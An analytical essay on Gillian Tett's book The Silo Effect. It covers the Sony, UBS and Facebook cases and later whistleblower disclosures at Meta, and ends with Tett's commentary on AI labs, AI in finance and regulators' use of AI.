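# Gillian Tett's The Silo Effect and its lessons for technology companies and AI labs

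## The book's argument, and the failures of Sony and UBS

In *The Silo Effect* (2015), the Financial Times journalist Gillian Tett asks why organisations full of capable people miss risks and opportunities that look obvious afterwards. She argues that large organisations divide into silos, groups that share too little information with each other to see the whole. Tett trained as an anthropologist and wrote her doctorate on marriage rituals in Tajikistan. In *Piercing the “silos” in government is challenging*, the British politician Vince Cable (2015) linked this background to her habit of observing bankers as a strange tribe. From 2005 she reported on the credit markets whose collapse set off the financial crisis of 2008.

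Tett's question came out of that crisis. In the book's opening note, reprinted in O'Leary (2015), *Building up and breaking down silos*, she lists the usual explanations (reckless bankers, mistaken regulators, bad incentives, careless rating agencies) and adds her own, that traders in the same bank did not know what other teams were doing. Porchlight Books' *The Silo Effect* lists her eight cases as Sony, UBS, the Bank of England, Michael Bloomberg's City Hall in New York, the Chicago police, Facebook, the Cleveland Clinic and the hedge fund BlueMountain Capital. The first part of the book covers organisations that silos damaged, and the second covers people who found ways round them. In the New York case, the simplest example of the idea, tenement fires kept surprising the fire department until an official began to predict them from the building inspectors' records.

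In New York, the problem was plainly a lack of information. Elsewhere in the book, the cause is less clear. Sometimes people did not know about a danger, and sometimes they knew but had no power, or no reason, to act. These two problems need different remedies, and both occurred at Sony and at UBS.

### Departments and categories

Tett had worked out the core of the argument five years earlier in *Silos and silences* (Tett, 2010), an article for the French central bank's *Financial Stability Review*. She described a financial world whose fragmentation was both "structural" and "cognitive". Structural fragmentation consists of the organisational silos defined above. Cognitive fragmentation consists of mental silos, which are fixed categories or habits of classification that keep people from noticing what does not fit.

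British financial regulation before the crisis shows how divisions between organisations and divisions in people's thinking reinforce each other. The Bank of England set monetary policy, and a separate agency, the Financial Services Authority, supervised individual banks. Officials came to treat these as separate subjects, so the two groups had little reason to contact each other. Economists at the Bank rarely connected monetary conditions with the boom in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of debt cut into slices for sale, even though CDOs were helping to create credit. Supervisors looked at one bank at a time and seldom drew conclusions about the system. Merging the offices would not have been enough. Tett writes that "flexible minds are as important as flexible structures," a line quoted in strategy+business' *Breaking Bad Barriers* (2016).

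The organisational half of Tett's argument is old. The management term "silo" goes back to Phil Ensor, a consultant who had run organisation development at the tyre maker Goodyear. In *The Functional Silo Syndrome* (1988), he described manufacturers in which communication ran down from the top and little crossed between functions, partly because each function had its own jargon. He attributed much of the problem to managers who wanted control and employees who avoided problems for fear of blame. The reviewer for *Finance & Development* (2015), the International Monetary Fund's magazine, called Tett's diagnosis clear "if hardly original", which is fair as far as the term and the complaint go.

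Tett adds ideas from anthropology, above all from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1972), Bourdieu argued that elites keep their position partly by shaping the mental map that a society uses to describe itself. The gaps in this map matter as much as its contents. They include social silences, which are subjects that a group never discusses because its members take them for granted or find them dull or unthinkable.

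Tett had encountered a social silence in her own trade, journalism. In 2004 she compared where financial activity was growing with what newspapers wrote about, and found that they covered shares widely but almost never mentioned credit derivatives. She later reported in *Silos and silences* on a database search of 116 million articles published between January 2000 and July 2007. Fewer than 200 mentioned structured investment vehicles, the funds at the centre of the first phase of the financial crisis, and all of those ran in specialist publications. She attributes the silence more to boredom than to conspiracy, because the subject was technical, with few named people or dramatic events, and editors did not want it. But like the silence Bourdieu described, this one also served somebody to a degree. Tett grants that most banks had an interest in keeping the market opaque, since opacity protected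 their margins.

None of this amounts to a case against specialists. Tett regards silos as an unavoidable result of size and complexity, because people have to sort the world into categories to function at all, and specialisation brings speed and accountability. Her advice, as strategy+business reports it, is to master silos before they master us. For that she recommends the stance of an insider-outsider, someone who knows a group from within but can still question its assumptions. The anthropology blog Savage Minds sets out the six principles she borrows for the purpose:

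- see life on the ground;
- listen and watch with an open mind, and look at the whole;
- attend to social silences;
- compare what people say with what they do;
- compare one society or group with another;
- accept that there are many ways to live.

The same review complained that power is missing from the list, an objection worth keeping in mind through both of the following cases.

### Sony

By 1999 Sony made consumer electronics and computers and owned a record label, so it had everything it needed for a digital successor to the Walkman, its portable cassette player. That autumn, it presented two digital music players at the Comdex trade show in Las Vegas. According to MediaPost's *Why Sony Missed the iPod*, the Memory Stick Walkman came from Sony's personal audio company, and the Vaio Music Clip came from the Vaio company, its computer business. Tett says a third rival product followed.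 The three products took sales from one another, and Apple released the iPod two years after the show.

In Somerset Webb's interview *Gillian Tett*, Tett says Sony didn't settle on one player because success had given each department something to protect. The people in charge of a winning product have a strong incentive to defend it, and at Sony they fought their colleagues instead of pooling hardware, software and music. She contrasts this with Apple, where Steve Jobs "basically bashed the different pieces of the company together".

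Sony's case differs from the New York fires. Sony showed both players in public at the same fair, so from then on, at least, each division must have known about the other's work. But neither had a reason to give way, or a superior able to insist on it. In Tett's own account, Apple's advantage was a forceful boss more than a free flow of information.

Howard Stringer, a former executive in American television, became Sony's chief executive in 2005 and set out to break down its divisions. Japan grows rice and has few grain silos, so his interpreter translated "silos" as "octopus pots", according to The Innovation Show. Stringer found teams that competed harder with one another than with other companies, and hundreds of Sony products that would not work together. He had a range of the gadgets laid out side by side, expecting the sight to embarrass his staff, but they were proud of how inventive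 they had been. Silo-busting (deliberate measures to connect groups) is supposed to let people see the whole picture, yet seeing it did not change their minds. Their reaction can be read as a mental silo, since they focused on the number of products and Stringer focused on the incompatibilities, but the display also did not change what a division stood to gain from having its own device.

MediaPost ranks silos as the main cause of Sony's failure, but it names two others. The company hoped that the analogue business, where it was strong, would last, and it preferred formats it could own to industry standards. Even a united Sony might have built a player that customers found awkward to use.

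### UBS

Readers can check Tett's account of UBS, the Swiss bank, in some detail, because the bank and its regulator both investigated the losses and published summaries in 2008.

The trouble lay in subprime mortgages, home loans to Americans with weak credit. Banks pooled the loans into bonds, pooled the bonds into CDOs, and cut each CDO into slices, or tranches, that absorb losses from the bottom up. The top slice, called the "super-senior", loses money only after defaults have wiped out every slice below it. Bankers at J.P. Morgan coined the name. In an early deal on $9.7 billion of loans, they transferred just $700 million of the risk because they thought larger losses were too unlikely to justify paying someone else to cover them, according to the London Review of Books' *Fool's Gold*.

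A CDO desk in New York, with 35 to 40 people at its peak, put such deals together for UBS. It sold the slices that investors wanted and kept the super-seniors, which paid too little interest to sell easily. Just before the crisis, UBS held $50 billion of them. It had bought $20.8 billion of that total from other firms, as the financial blogger Felix Salmon pointed out in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, citing the bank's report. The trade made sense to the desk because UBS lent money to its trading businesses at the low rates its credit rating allowed, and the super-seniors paid slightly more than that. The margin was thin, so the desk needed a very large holding to earn much.

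The bank's systems then reduced the measured risk of this holding to almost nothing, in two steps. The first depended on the holding's credit rating. UBS measured market risk mainly by value-at-risk, an estimate from past prices of how much a position is likely to lose. The super-seniors had the top rating, AAA, so the calculation used the price history assigned to that rating, which covered five calm years. Even an unhedged position therefore added little to measured risk.

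As a second step, the desk bought protection against the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses on many super-seniors, since past prices suggested that losses would never exceed that, and then treated the position as fully hedged. A $1 billion holding with 3 per cent protection would appear as zero in the risk reports, which showed positions net of hedges. If the holding fell by 30 per cent, the hedge would pay $30 million and the bank would lose the other $270 million.

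Once people had put the super-seniors in the "safe" category, they stopped examining them. *Silos and silences* quotes Peter Kurer, a board member who later became chairman, as telling the Financial Times that the term "super-senior" was unfamiliar to most of the board until the summer of 2007. Risk staff had told the board that the securities were AAA, like US government bonds. But when a market deteriorates, the lower slices that protect a super-senior can erode quite suddenly, a weakness that government bonds don't have.

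Different groups at UBS each had part of the relevant information. The table draws on *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a summary by the regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, and on the bank's own report to shareholders. Part of the shareholder report survives in *UBS gives a candid account of where it all went wrong*, an online post that also reprints The Economist's article on the affair.

| Group | What it could see | What it did not see or examine |
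|---|---|---|
| CDO desk | The size of its own super-senior holdings | The quality of the mortgages underneath |
| Market risk control | Value-at-risk, worked out from the trading desk's data | Borrowers' credit scores, the age of the loans, whether a given security was a CDO |
| Credit risk control | New deals awaiting approval; the firms that sold UBS some of its hedges | The growing danger that those firms would fail just as the CDOs fell |
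| Fixed-income research | The worsening state of subprime loans | Any threat to AAA securities |
| Group internal audit | Weak systems; the way AAA-rated CDO slices can erode | Subprime risk in the investment bank's own portfolio |
| Senior management | Net figures and optimistic reports | The gross total |

Nobody added up UBS's subprime holdings, partly for clerical reasons. Three separate businesses held the assets: the CDO desk, an internal hedge fund named Dillon Read Capital Management, and the unit that looked after the bank's cash reserve, which alone had $30 billion in asset-backed securities in June 2007. Data on the underlying loans was incomplete, and netting removed hedged positions. UBS approved deals one by one and set no overall ceiling on most of these positions. Senior managers were watching hedge funds and loans to heavily indebted companies, which they had classified as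 risky. The chairman and chief executive got their first full view of the subprime holdings on 6 August 2007, too late to do much about them.

Those rows contain the best evidence for Tett's thesis. Traders knew how much UBS held, analysts down the hall knew the loans were going bad, and the auditors had told a group risk committee that a AAA-rated CDO could collapse in a way other AAA debt would not. Together, these facts are alarming. The committee asked for a closer look at whether the investment bank had similar exposures, but it got the answer after the crisis had begun.

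Tett puts UBS's total loss at "almost $19 billion", as quoted in the critical blog post *Gillian Tett, if you find yourself in a silo* (2015). That matches the shareholder report, which covers write-downs of $18.7 billion up to the end of 2007, according to FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes*. But by the middle of 2008, write-downs had reached $42.8 billion, including about $21.7 billion on super-seniors, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission.

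The inquiries support Tett on the central point. UBS did not know the extent of its exposure until August 2007, and the commission attributed this to "significant organizational weaknesses". It found no evidence that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely for a bigger bonus. The bank's version calls for some caution, because UBS's own lawyers and internal auditors prepared the underlying investigation and did not set out to establish who was personally responsible. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* lists the outside help they had. A bank in that position has reasons to prefer an explanation that blames the organisation rather than individuals, but the regulator made its own inquiries and reached the same conclusion.

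Both documents also describe many problems other than silos. UBS wanted to catch up with its rivals in bond trading, and cheap internal funding encouraged large positions. Its pay system gave staff "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term", according to the shareholder report quoted by Lanka Business Online. Some people at the bank had some of the relevant knowledge and passed it on, but it made no difference. Senior executives raised concerns about the American housing market in September 2006 and accepted the investment bankers' assurances. In early 2007 the bank's treasury proposed a cap on assets that would be hard to sell, without success. Risk controllers worked under daily pressure from traders who found them slow and obstructive.

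One episode shows how hard it can be to tell whether traders overlooked a risk out of ignorance or because of their incentives. In the second quarter of 2007, the CDO desk disregarded its own analysis of the market, bought billions of dollars more and asked for higher limits. Fortune's *How UBS came undone* (2008) treats this simply as a failure of risk management. The Swiss commission took the continued buying as a sign that the traders sincerely believed they were safe, since people who expect a crash do not ask to buy more. The commission's account of their motive is more persuasive, though a desk whose profits depend on an asset being safe has little reason to test whether it is.

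In *Silos and silences*, Tett wrote that the department earning the most usually had the most power and could rebuff attempts at oversight, and that risk managers had little power compared with the CDO desk. On her own evidence, fragmentation explains why nobody knew the total exposure, but the balance of power largely explains why the people with doubts lost the argument.

Better communication inside UBS would not have solved another problem. *Gillian Tett, if you find yourself in a silo* objects that the rules themselves treated highly rated assets as nearly riskless and let banks borrow up to 62 times their capital against them. If regulators, rating agencies and rival banks all assumed that AAA assets were safe, UBS's departments could have talked constantly and still agreed that they were. The commission also found that virtually all other market players made the same mistakes. Yet some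 competitors had begun to cut their exposure in the third quarter of 2006, so it was possible to escape the shared assumption.

### A concept without a theory

Tett lectured on the book at the Santa Fe Institute, an American research centre that studies complex systems. An anthropologist who attended but had not read the book described the lecture in a comment on the Savage Minds review. According to the comment, listeners wanted to know how silos form and collapse, whether there are degrees of "siloness", and whether some silos are useful and in what surroundings. The reviewer replied that the book answers some of these questions.

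The Silo Effect mainly explains how silos form. People naturally classify things, organisations need more divisions as they grow, and success gives the members of a division a reason to protect its boundaries. Drives for efficiency then remove the slack that would let people explore other divisions. The second half of the book offers remedies, such as Facebook's practice of moving staff between teams, but these are examples of what managers tried and don't explain when such measures work.

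The Silo Effect says much less about how silos are useful. Tett accepts that organisations need them but gives no test for telling a good one from a bad one, and such a test can't be drawn from cases picked because they ended in disaster. UBS's research analysts, for example, worked apart from the trading desks. Banks have a sound reason for this arrangement, since an analyst who answers to the traders may find it awkward to publish bad news about what they hold. The separation may well have helped the analysts write frankly about subprime loans, but it also made them easy to ignore.

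## Facebook's attempt to prevent silos, and what followed

Facebook is the book's main example of a technology company whose managers tried to prevent silos from forming. Garvan's review for Irish Tech News quotes a senior executive in the book as saying, "We want to be the anti-Sony, the anti-Microsoft." Tett used the phrase herself in a television interview, transcribed in CNN's *Financial Times’ Gillian Tett to Fareed Zakaria*. She praised Facebook for moving staff between teams and for buildings where people keep bumping into each other. She also praised its managers for stopping from time to time to think about the company's social structure, which she thought was perhaps most important.

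### Bootcamp, Hackamonth and the open office

Facebook's managers were worried about growth. Robin Dunbar, a British anthropologist, had estimated from the brain and group sizes of primates that a person can maintain about 150 stable relationships. In a company much larger than that, people can't know all their colleagues. Facebook had about 15 engineers in January 2006 and more than doubled the number every year, so by the summer of 2008 the engineering team was about to pass Dunbar's number.

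Andrew Bosworth, the engineer who started Bootcamp that summer, described it in a post for Facebook (2009). Every new engineer, whether a recent graduate or a director, spent six weeks fixing real bugs across the code base, with senior engineers as mentors. Many changed the live site within their first week. After the six weeks, they chose which team to join. Jocelyn Goldfein, a director of engineering, had been a vice president at the software company VMware and had not written code for seven years when she joined. Facebook gave her a laptop and five bugs to fix. In Stanford eCorner's *Deep Inside Facebook* (2013), she explained Bootcamp's social purpose: "before you identify with a particular team, you identify with Facebook".

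Bosworth reported that people who had joined at the same time stayed in touch after going to different teams, and that these bonds prevented silos. But he listed this as a surprising extra benefit of Bootcamp, whose primary goal was to teach the code and good habits. He described Bootcamp and its sister programmes as "meant to break down barriers between teams" only later, in an interview with Facebook (2012). The "social experiments" that Tett admired were therefore less deliberate at the start than they looked in 2015. Summaries of the book say that all new employees went through Bootcamp, while Bosworth's post describes a programme for engineers.

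Hackamonth also began as a response to a practical problem. In 2010 Facebook had several urgent projects with nobody working on them, and two requests for volunteers got no reply. According to Facebook's *Hackamonth* (2011), managers responded by inviting engineers who had spent more than a year on one project to join another team for a month. Their old teams had to treat them as unavailable. The company hoped to have about 10 per cent of its engineers on loan at any time, which would move people to urgent work and might also spread knowledge.

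There is more evidence for Hackamonth than for the other measures, though not much. About 35 engineers took part in three trials, some as volunteers and some picked at random with the right to refuse. Nearly all said they would recommend it, most of the projects reached the main site, and at least one engineer in each round stayed with the new team for good. Life Club's *The Silo Effect Summary and Review* puts the share who stay at about half. By 2012 Bosworth said Facebook expected people to move every 18 months or so, and that most did move every two years. These figures show that people moved and liked it, but not that a team learned of a danger it would otherwise have missed.

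When Facebook took over its campus, it told the builders to knock down every wall that wasn't structural. Goldfein admitted that open rooms make programmers less productive, and the company put headphones in vending machines to help them concentrate. Facebook accepted the lost productivity because it wanted every employee to know what was going on. Goldfein gave no measurement of whether they did. She told Tett that nobody has time to follow all the other project teams day to day, so the company needs a "rich surface of community and information sharing".

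Mike Schroepfer, who became chief technology officer, added a rule about how employees talked about other teams. iMeet Central's *“The Silo Effect” puts your business to the test* quotes him as saying that managers interrupted anyone who spoke of "those idiots in team six" or "those stupid marketing guys". He thought that people who stop seeing another team as individuals soon have trouble working with it. The rule is sensible, but the evidence for it again comes from the executive who enforced it.

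Tett's evidence about Facebook was mostly testimony from the people in charge, at a company that was growing very fast. *Breaking Silos*, a sympathetic post from Then Do Better that quotes her conclusion at length, notes that she doesn't analyze her stories rigorously. She also didn't compare Facebook with a similar company that had left its teams alone.

The chapter seems to include a warning about the whole approach. According to Life Club's summary, Facebook could become "one giant silo of its own", and only new people and new ideas can prevent this. Tett's own wording may be milder than this paraphrase. The danger is still real, since a programme that makes recruits loyal to the company before their team may also make them slower to believe the company's critics. The openness also applied only to staff. The journalist Fisher, in *How Big Tech’s Obsession With Engagement Destabilized Society*,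 compared a visit to the headquarters with entering the Vatican, "a center of power shrouded in secrecy".

### The advertising team next door

Antonio García Martínez worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2013 as its first product manager for ad targeting. His memoir *Chaos Monkeys* (2016) describes the campus that Tett admired, but from the viewpoint of a less favoured team. The people who built the app sat near the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, while the advertising team was in the next building, "held at arm's length". In a year there, García Martínez saw Zuckerberg in the advertising area once, walking in circles to complete his daily 10,000 steps.

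The distance affected decisions. In 2012, with Facebook about to go public and its revenue flattening, García Martínez proposed three new ways to target ads. One would have tracked people's browsing through the Like buttons on other companies' websites. A colleague condensed months of discussion into one page of bullet points and left out the long arguments over privacy when presenting it. Nobody looked at the technical diagrams. Zuckerberg asked whether the Like-button data would make more money, was told it probably wouldn't, and approved the use of outside data without the Like button. The company then took another year to choose between the two remaining proposals.

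García Martínez lost that argument and his job, and he reconstructed the dialogue from memory, so his tone isn't fully reliable. But he describes the kind of silo Bootcamp was supposed to prevent. It resulted from what the chief executive found interesting, and the open floor plan did little to help because the team was in another building.

In an interview two years later, FRONTLINE's *Antonio García Martínez* (2018), he gave an example of what such a team could miss. When political campaigns asked for special advertising features, he usually ignored them because their budgets were small and would vanish after the election. He said nobody in advertising gave much thought to how people might use precise targeting in politics. Facebook's security staff were good at catching pornography and adults who approached children, but he thought the company was much worse at recognising harm to a whole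 society. This is a mental silo, because the categories staff used covered wrongdoing by individuals but not harm on that scale.

He also said that "nobody saw that coming" of Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, but the company had been warned. Reuters reported in 2018 that Aela Callan, a journalist on a fellowship at Stanford, met Elliot Schrage, Facebook's head of communications, in November 2013 to warn him about hate speech in Myanmar. She said he did not connect her with anyone who could deal with it. In early 2015 Facebook had two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. The company conceded in November 2018 that it had not done enough. Of Facebook's harms, this one fits Tett's theory best, because one department received a warning that didn't reach people able to act on it. But the number of Burmese speakers was a decision about money rather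 than a result of silos.

### Who knew, and who decided

A harm counts as a silo failure only if it happened because people lacked knowledge. In much of what emerged about Facebook after 2015, the people in charge knew about the problem and chose not to act, so moving engineers between teams would not have helped.

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on election misinformation, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. The Wall Street Journal published the first reports on them that September in its series *The Facebook Files*. One slide by Instagram's researchers read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to the Journal, top executives had reviewed this research, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg had cited it.

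Facebook replied that the newspaper had misread the research. Some of the studies involved only about 40 teenagers, and on 11 of 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, girls who were struggling more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. This is a fair objection to treating the slide as proof of harm, since the girls were reporting their own impressions, but it doesn't suggest that the findings failed to reach top executives.

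The documents on the News Feed are stronger evidence. In January 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by how much interaction between people they would provoke, a change that García Martínez took as a sign that the company was learning. Facebook's researchers then found that the new formula favoured angry and misleading posts. In 2020 an integrity manager proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend a correction, already in use for political and health posts, to other subjects. By her account, he did not want to do it if it greatly reduced interaction. Zuckerberg later called the idea that Facebook pushes angry content for profit "deeply illogical", because advertisers dislike appearing beside it. He may have been sincere about the general aim, but he had the researchers' case for this proposal in front of him and apparently gave more weight to interaction.

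Haugen told a Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that Facebook was deliberately flat and that "the metrics make the decision". If she was right, the lack of hierarchy that appealed to Tett also meant that no particular person had to answer for a harmful result. The leak is also evidence against a silo explanation. Haugen could read so much research from other teams because Facebook let staff read one another's internal discussions. Soon after the disclosures, the company closed some safety discussion groups to most employees.

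Haugen also criticised the break-up of her old team, Civic Integrity, in December 2020. This safety team had its own leadership, outside the product teams whose work it checked. Time magazine reported that its 200 or so members followed an informal oath to serve "the people's interest first, not Facebook's". Haugen said managers dissolved it because the American election had passed without riots. In January 2021, a crowd stormed the Capitol. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for integrity, answered that Facebook had merged the team into a larger one so that other areas, such as health, could use its methods.

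Rosen's explanation closely matches Tett's advice to spread specialists around so that others learn what they know. But the team lost its leader and its separate standing in arguments with product managers. A reorganisation can help specialists share their knowledge while weakening their position, a problem that recurs with OpenAI's safety teams.

Arturo Béjar's case is hard to explain by executives' ignorance. According to a book sample from Penguin Random House, he left Facebook in 2015 and returned in 2019 to a company whose staff had been doubling every year and a half. He worked on a survey in which about one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. In October 2021 he emailed the results to Zuckerberg and other senior executives, and he told the Senate in 2023 that they had not dealt with the problem. Meta, as Facebook's parent company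 was by then called, said that such surveys had led to new features, including warnings on hurtful comments.

The testimony of September 2025 is harder to classify. Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had researched Meta's virtual-reality products, told a Senate subcommittee that after Haugen's leak the company had restricted research into harm to children. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. He said a superior ordered the recording and notes deleted. Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from selected examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in this part of the business since 2022, and that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

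If the two researchers are right, some executives may not have known how often this happened, because the company discouraged staff from collecting that information. Their ignorance would itself be a result of power. Better communication between departments would not have solved this, because departments could not share findings that staff were not allowed to record.

### The objection about power

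The anthropologist who reviewed the book for Savage Minds had raised this problem before any of the disclosures. She observed that political interests kept silos in place in Tett's own cases, even where committed insiders tried to remove them. She called Facebook's measures innovative, but said the company adopted them to encourage "a particular kind of profit oriented thinking". She wanted to add politics to Tett's six principles as a seventh and put it first. In *The arts at Facebook*, the media scholar Turner is similarly suspicious of the company's offices, and describes the art it commissioned for them as an "aesthetic infrastructure for surveillance capitalism".

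A commenter on the review defended Tett. He wrote that people inside an organisation who are in a position to change it already think about power constantly, so an outsider who tells them to consider it adds nothing. In his view, the six principles are useful because they get these people to think about something else.

Tett has a better answer in her own account of power. She told strategy+business that successful people in a department will "defend it at all costs", and that this creates power structures which become an obstacle. In her book's conclusion, excerpted by Then Do Better, she also writes that staff won't collaborate if the company pays them only for their own group's results, however many open-plan offices it builds. This account works well for Sony, where each division had a product to protect.

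Tett's argument about silos works less well for the later Facebook. The ranking formula didn't depend on one department protecting its territory, because the whole company aimed to increase use. García Martínez said that Zuckerberg let the team responsible for growth "do whatever they want". Paying everyone for the company's success, as Tett's argument suggests, would give departments less reason to fight each other, but it would also give them all the same reason to dislike a finding that threatened that success.

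Power can also stop knowledge from reaching leaders. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy executive, published a memoir about the company in 2025. Naked Capitalism's *Explosive New Book Argues Facebook Is a Global Engine of Harm* (2025) says the memoir shows Zuckerberg living in a bubble "where no one dares contradict him". Meta dismissed the book as a mix of old claims and false accusations. If her portrait is even partly accurate, some bad news may never have reached him, even though Facebook had removed all the internal barriers it could.

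### A laboratory beside the chief executive

Meta took a different approach when it reorganised its work on AI. In June 2025 Zuckerberg brought the company's AI groups together as Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI. In August Wang divided the organisation into four:

- TBD Lab, a small group that trains the largest models;
- FAIR, Meta's older laboratory for fundamental research;
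- a group for products and applied research;
- a group for infrastructure.

That December, The New York Times reported that TBD Lab worked in its own space next to Zuckerberg's office. In October, Meta had cut about 600 jobs across the other three groups but spared TBD Lab. Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Bootcamp was based on nearly the opposite belief, that a growing company needs more conversations between people who would otherwise never meet.

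The same newspaper described a dispute between the new laboratory and two veterans. Bosworth, the founder of Bootcamp and by now chief technology officer, and Chris Cox, the head of product, wanted Wang's group to train its model on Facebook and Instagram data to improve the feeds and the advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. Each side understood what the other wanted, so the dispute was about priorities, and Zuckerberg had the authority to settle it.

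The separation was only partial. In March 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal, Meta set up an applied AI engineering organisation under Bosworth to supply TBD Lab with data and tools, with as many as 50 people reporting to a single manager. TBD Lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April, and Meta put it into its AI assistant. The lab had a route into the company's products and sat closer to the chief executive than García Martínez's advertising team ever had. The older researchers at FAIR, meanwhile, had lost colleagues and influence.

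## What Tett has said about technology companies and AI

Most of Tett's remarks on AI concern the distance between the people who build the technology and everyone else. The Silo Effect is about a different problem, divisions inside organisations. A divide between Meta's new laboratory and the rest of Meta would be an example. The two problems are easy to confuse because both involve groups that don't talk. But a company whose teams talk constantly can still know little about the people its products affect, and rotating its engineers won't help with that. It needs contact with outsiders, such as anthropologists, or regulators and reporters who understand the technology.

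There is no known text in which Tett discusses silos between an AI developer's safety, research and product teams. The closest known remark is a joke she made in December 2024 while interviewing James Manyika, a senior Google executive, at Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute. She said that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had "such a complicated structure" that she never quite knew what anyone there did.

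### Geeks, anthropologists and a second AI

At a conference in 2016, Tett shared a stage with danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher who had moved from computer science to anthropology. Worth's *Privacy, Trust and The Future of Digital Relationships* gives the transcript. Tett recalled a "huge tribal divide" at university between the geeks and the anthropologists in tie-dye, who generally didn't speak to them. She hoped people like boyd would bridge it. She said that if technologists don't think about culture, technology "just intensifies the existing cultural patterns in ways that are fantastically dangerous".

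boyd had just described how that can happen. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, searched for her own name on Google and saw advertisements suggesting that she had an arrest record. She then tried a long list of baby names and found that Black names brought up such advertisements more often than white ones. Google's system learned from clicks. People who searched for Black names clicked on the arrest advertisements more, so the system showed more of them. Nobody at Google had to intend this, or even to know which names were Black.

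A mental silo would explain the oversight if the engineers thought of clicks only as a sign of relevance and had no category for the prejudice in them. boyd also said that what people do with data comes down to power, a subject critics found missing from Tett's book. She said this includes which questions people choose to ask and "who are they willing to throw under the bus".

At the end of the session, Tett compared technology with finance. She said one reason for the 2008 crisis was that almost nobody understood what "those geeks in finance" were doing "in their own little silo", and that something very similar was happening in technology. She was using "silo" to mean a whole industry, a much broader sense than a department at Sony or UBS. She blamed journalists, including herself, for failing to explain finance to the public. She added that banks and technology companies spend more on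 public relations than most news organisations have in total, so by her account money was also part of the reason the public didn't understand.

In her book *Anthro-Vision* (2021), Tett extended the argument to technical tools in general. *Introducing the Other “AI”* (Tett, 2021), an extract in the magazine Sapiens, lists failed economic forecasts, wrong opinion polls and innovations that turned dangerous. Tett thinks such tools have their uses, but that their makers built them with "tunnel vision", assuming that one set of parameters can capture the world. This works only while the past is a good guide to the future. She compares relying on the tools to crossing a dark wood at night while looking only at a compass, when even someone with an excellent compass can hit a tree. Her criticism fits the risk model at UBS, which used prices from five calm years.

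AI appears in that extract only as one item in a list of modern troubles. The book's link to AI is a slogan promising a second AI, "anthropology intelligence". The slogan appears in the slides for Tett's June 2021 webinar, *Why AI Needs Another “AI”*, as "a world drowning in AI needs a second AI". This still offered little argument about AI in particular.

In a lecture at Newnham College, Cambridge, on 8 May 2024, Tett warned that a small and homogeneous group was developing the new technologies, and that the same problem had done great damage in finance (Newnham College, *The Margaret Anstee Centre Annual Lecture 2024*, 2024). Before the crash, bankers had lost touch with their customers' lives. Afterwards, some risk managers began to consider culture as well as numbers. She called on universities to break down the silos between social scientists and computer scientists.

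At Chatham House that December, she said that most AI scientists have no training in "joining up the dots" and sound to others as if they are speaking gobbledygook. She presented Manyika, who has a doctorate in AI and used to work at the consultancy McKinsey, as an exception and a cultural translator. He resembles the insider-outsider of The Silo Effect, but he also works for Google, and a company's translator may find it easier to explain the company to the public than to convey the public's objections to the company.

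### AI in her columns on finance

Tett's columns of 2025 and 2026 deal with AI largely through finance. In October 2025 she wrote about recent deals between OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and others, in which suppliers helped fund their own customers (quoted in DeLong, 2025, *Yes: AI Is a Bubble*). She thought these "circular flows" echoed the "hairball" of connections that credit derivatives had created between banks and insurers before 2008, which hid large concentrations of risk.

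This is the closest her writing on AI comes to the UBS case. The economist DeLong shares her alarm about the financing, but he thinks that for now it is a bad sign only for people who have bet on large long-term profits from AI.

Tett turned to the banks that use the technology in *Humans still matter more than AI in finance* (May 2026). A New York financier told her that his 2025 summer interns, the first to grow up with AI, had seemed brilliant until senior colleagues questioned them and found their ideas shallow. His firm made fewer job offers and began to look for more humanities students. Tett concedes that this is one anecdote and that counter-examples probably exist.

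She also compares two surveys. In one by Nvidia, which sells AI chips, 89 per cent of finance executives said that AI was raising revenue. In the other, the Judge Business School in Cambridge questioned 628 finance companies, AI companies and regulators. Only 40 per cent reported any increase in profit, 43 per cent saw no change, and 76 per cent of large financial groups had trouble measuring AI's value. Both results could be right, because revenue can rise without profit. She is more worried by the finding that regulators use AI about half as much as the companies they supervise.

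Tett's July 2026 column, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic, presents AI as a possible remedy for silos. It discusses what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "sludge", meaning paperwork and other friction that wastes people's time or money. Some of it arises when regulators in neighbouring fields write overlapping rules. San Francisco's municipal code runs to 16 million words, too many for officials to check for duplication by hand. A Stanford team examined it with AI, and according to Tett, legislators then dropped or merged 36 per cent of the rules under review. The method resembles the New York fire predictions in The Silo Effect. Tett also lists obstacles, including officials with few AI skills and models that invent things or apply a standard too rigidly.

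In September she asked whether AI could cause a financial crisis, in a column that appeared in English as The Straits Times' *How can we tackle AI's financial risks?* (2026). She worried most that criminals or hostile states would use AI to attack the computer systems of banks and markets. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world financial system for the G20 governments, had just said much the same. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, called AI-driven cyber risk the "most immediate concern" and told companies to prepare for failures that hit many of them at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

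Tett drew her recommendations from a meeting in Cambridge, where about 300 teams had proposed AI tools for regulators. She discloses that she advises the initiative that hosted it, so she isn't a detached judge of its success. In Al Bayan's Arabic version of the column, she says that regulators can't wait for new laws and should use their existing powers inventively. She wants them to end their isolation from one another and to build AI tools themselves, partly to understand the technology. This last idea resembles anthropological fieldwork, with the regulator as the insider-outsider.

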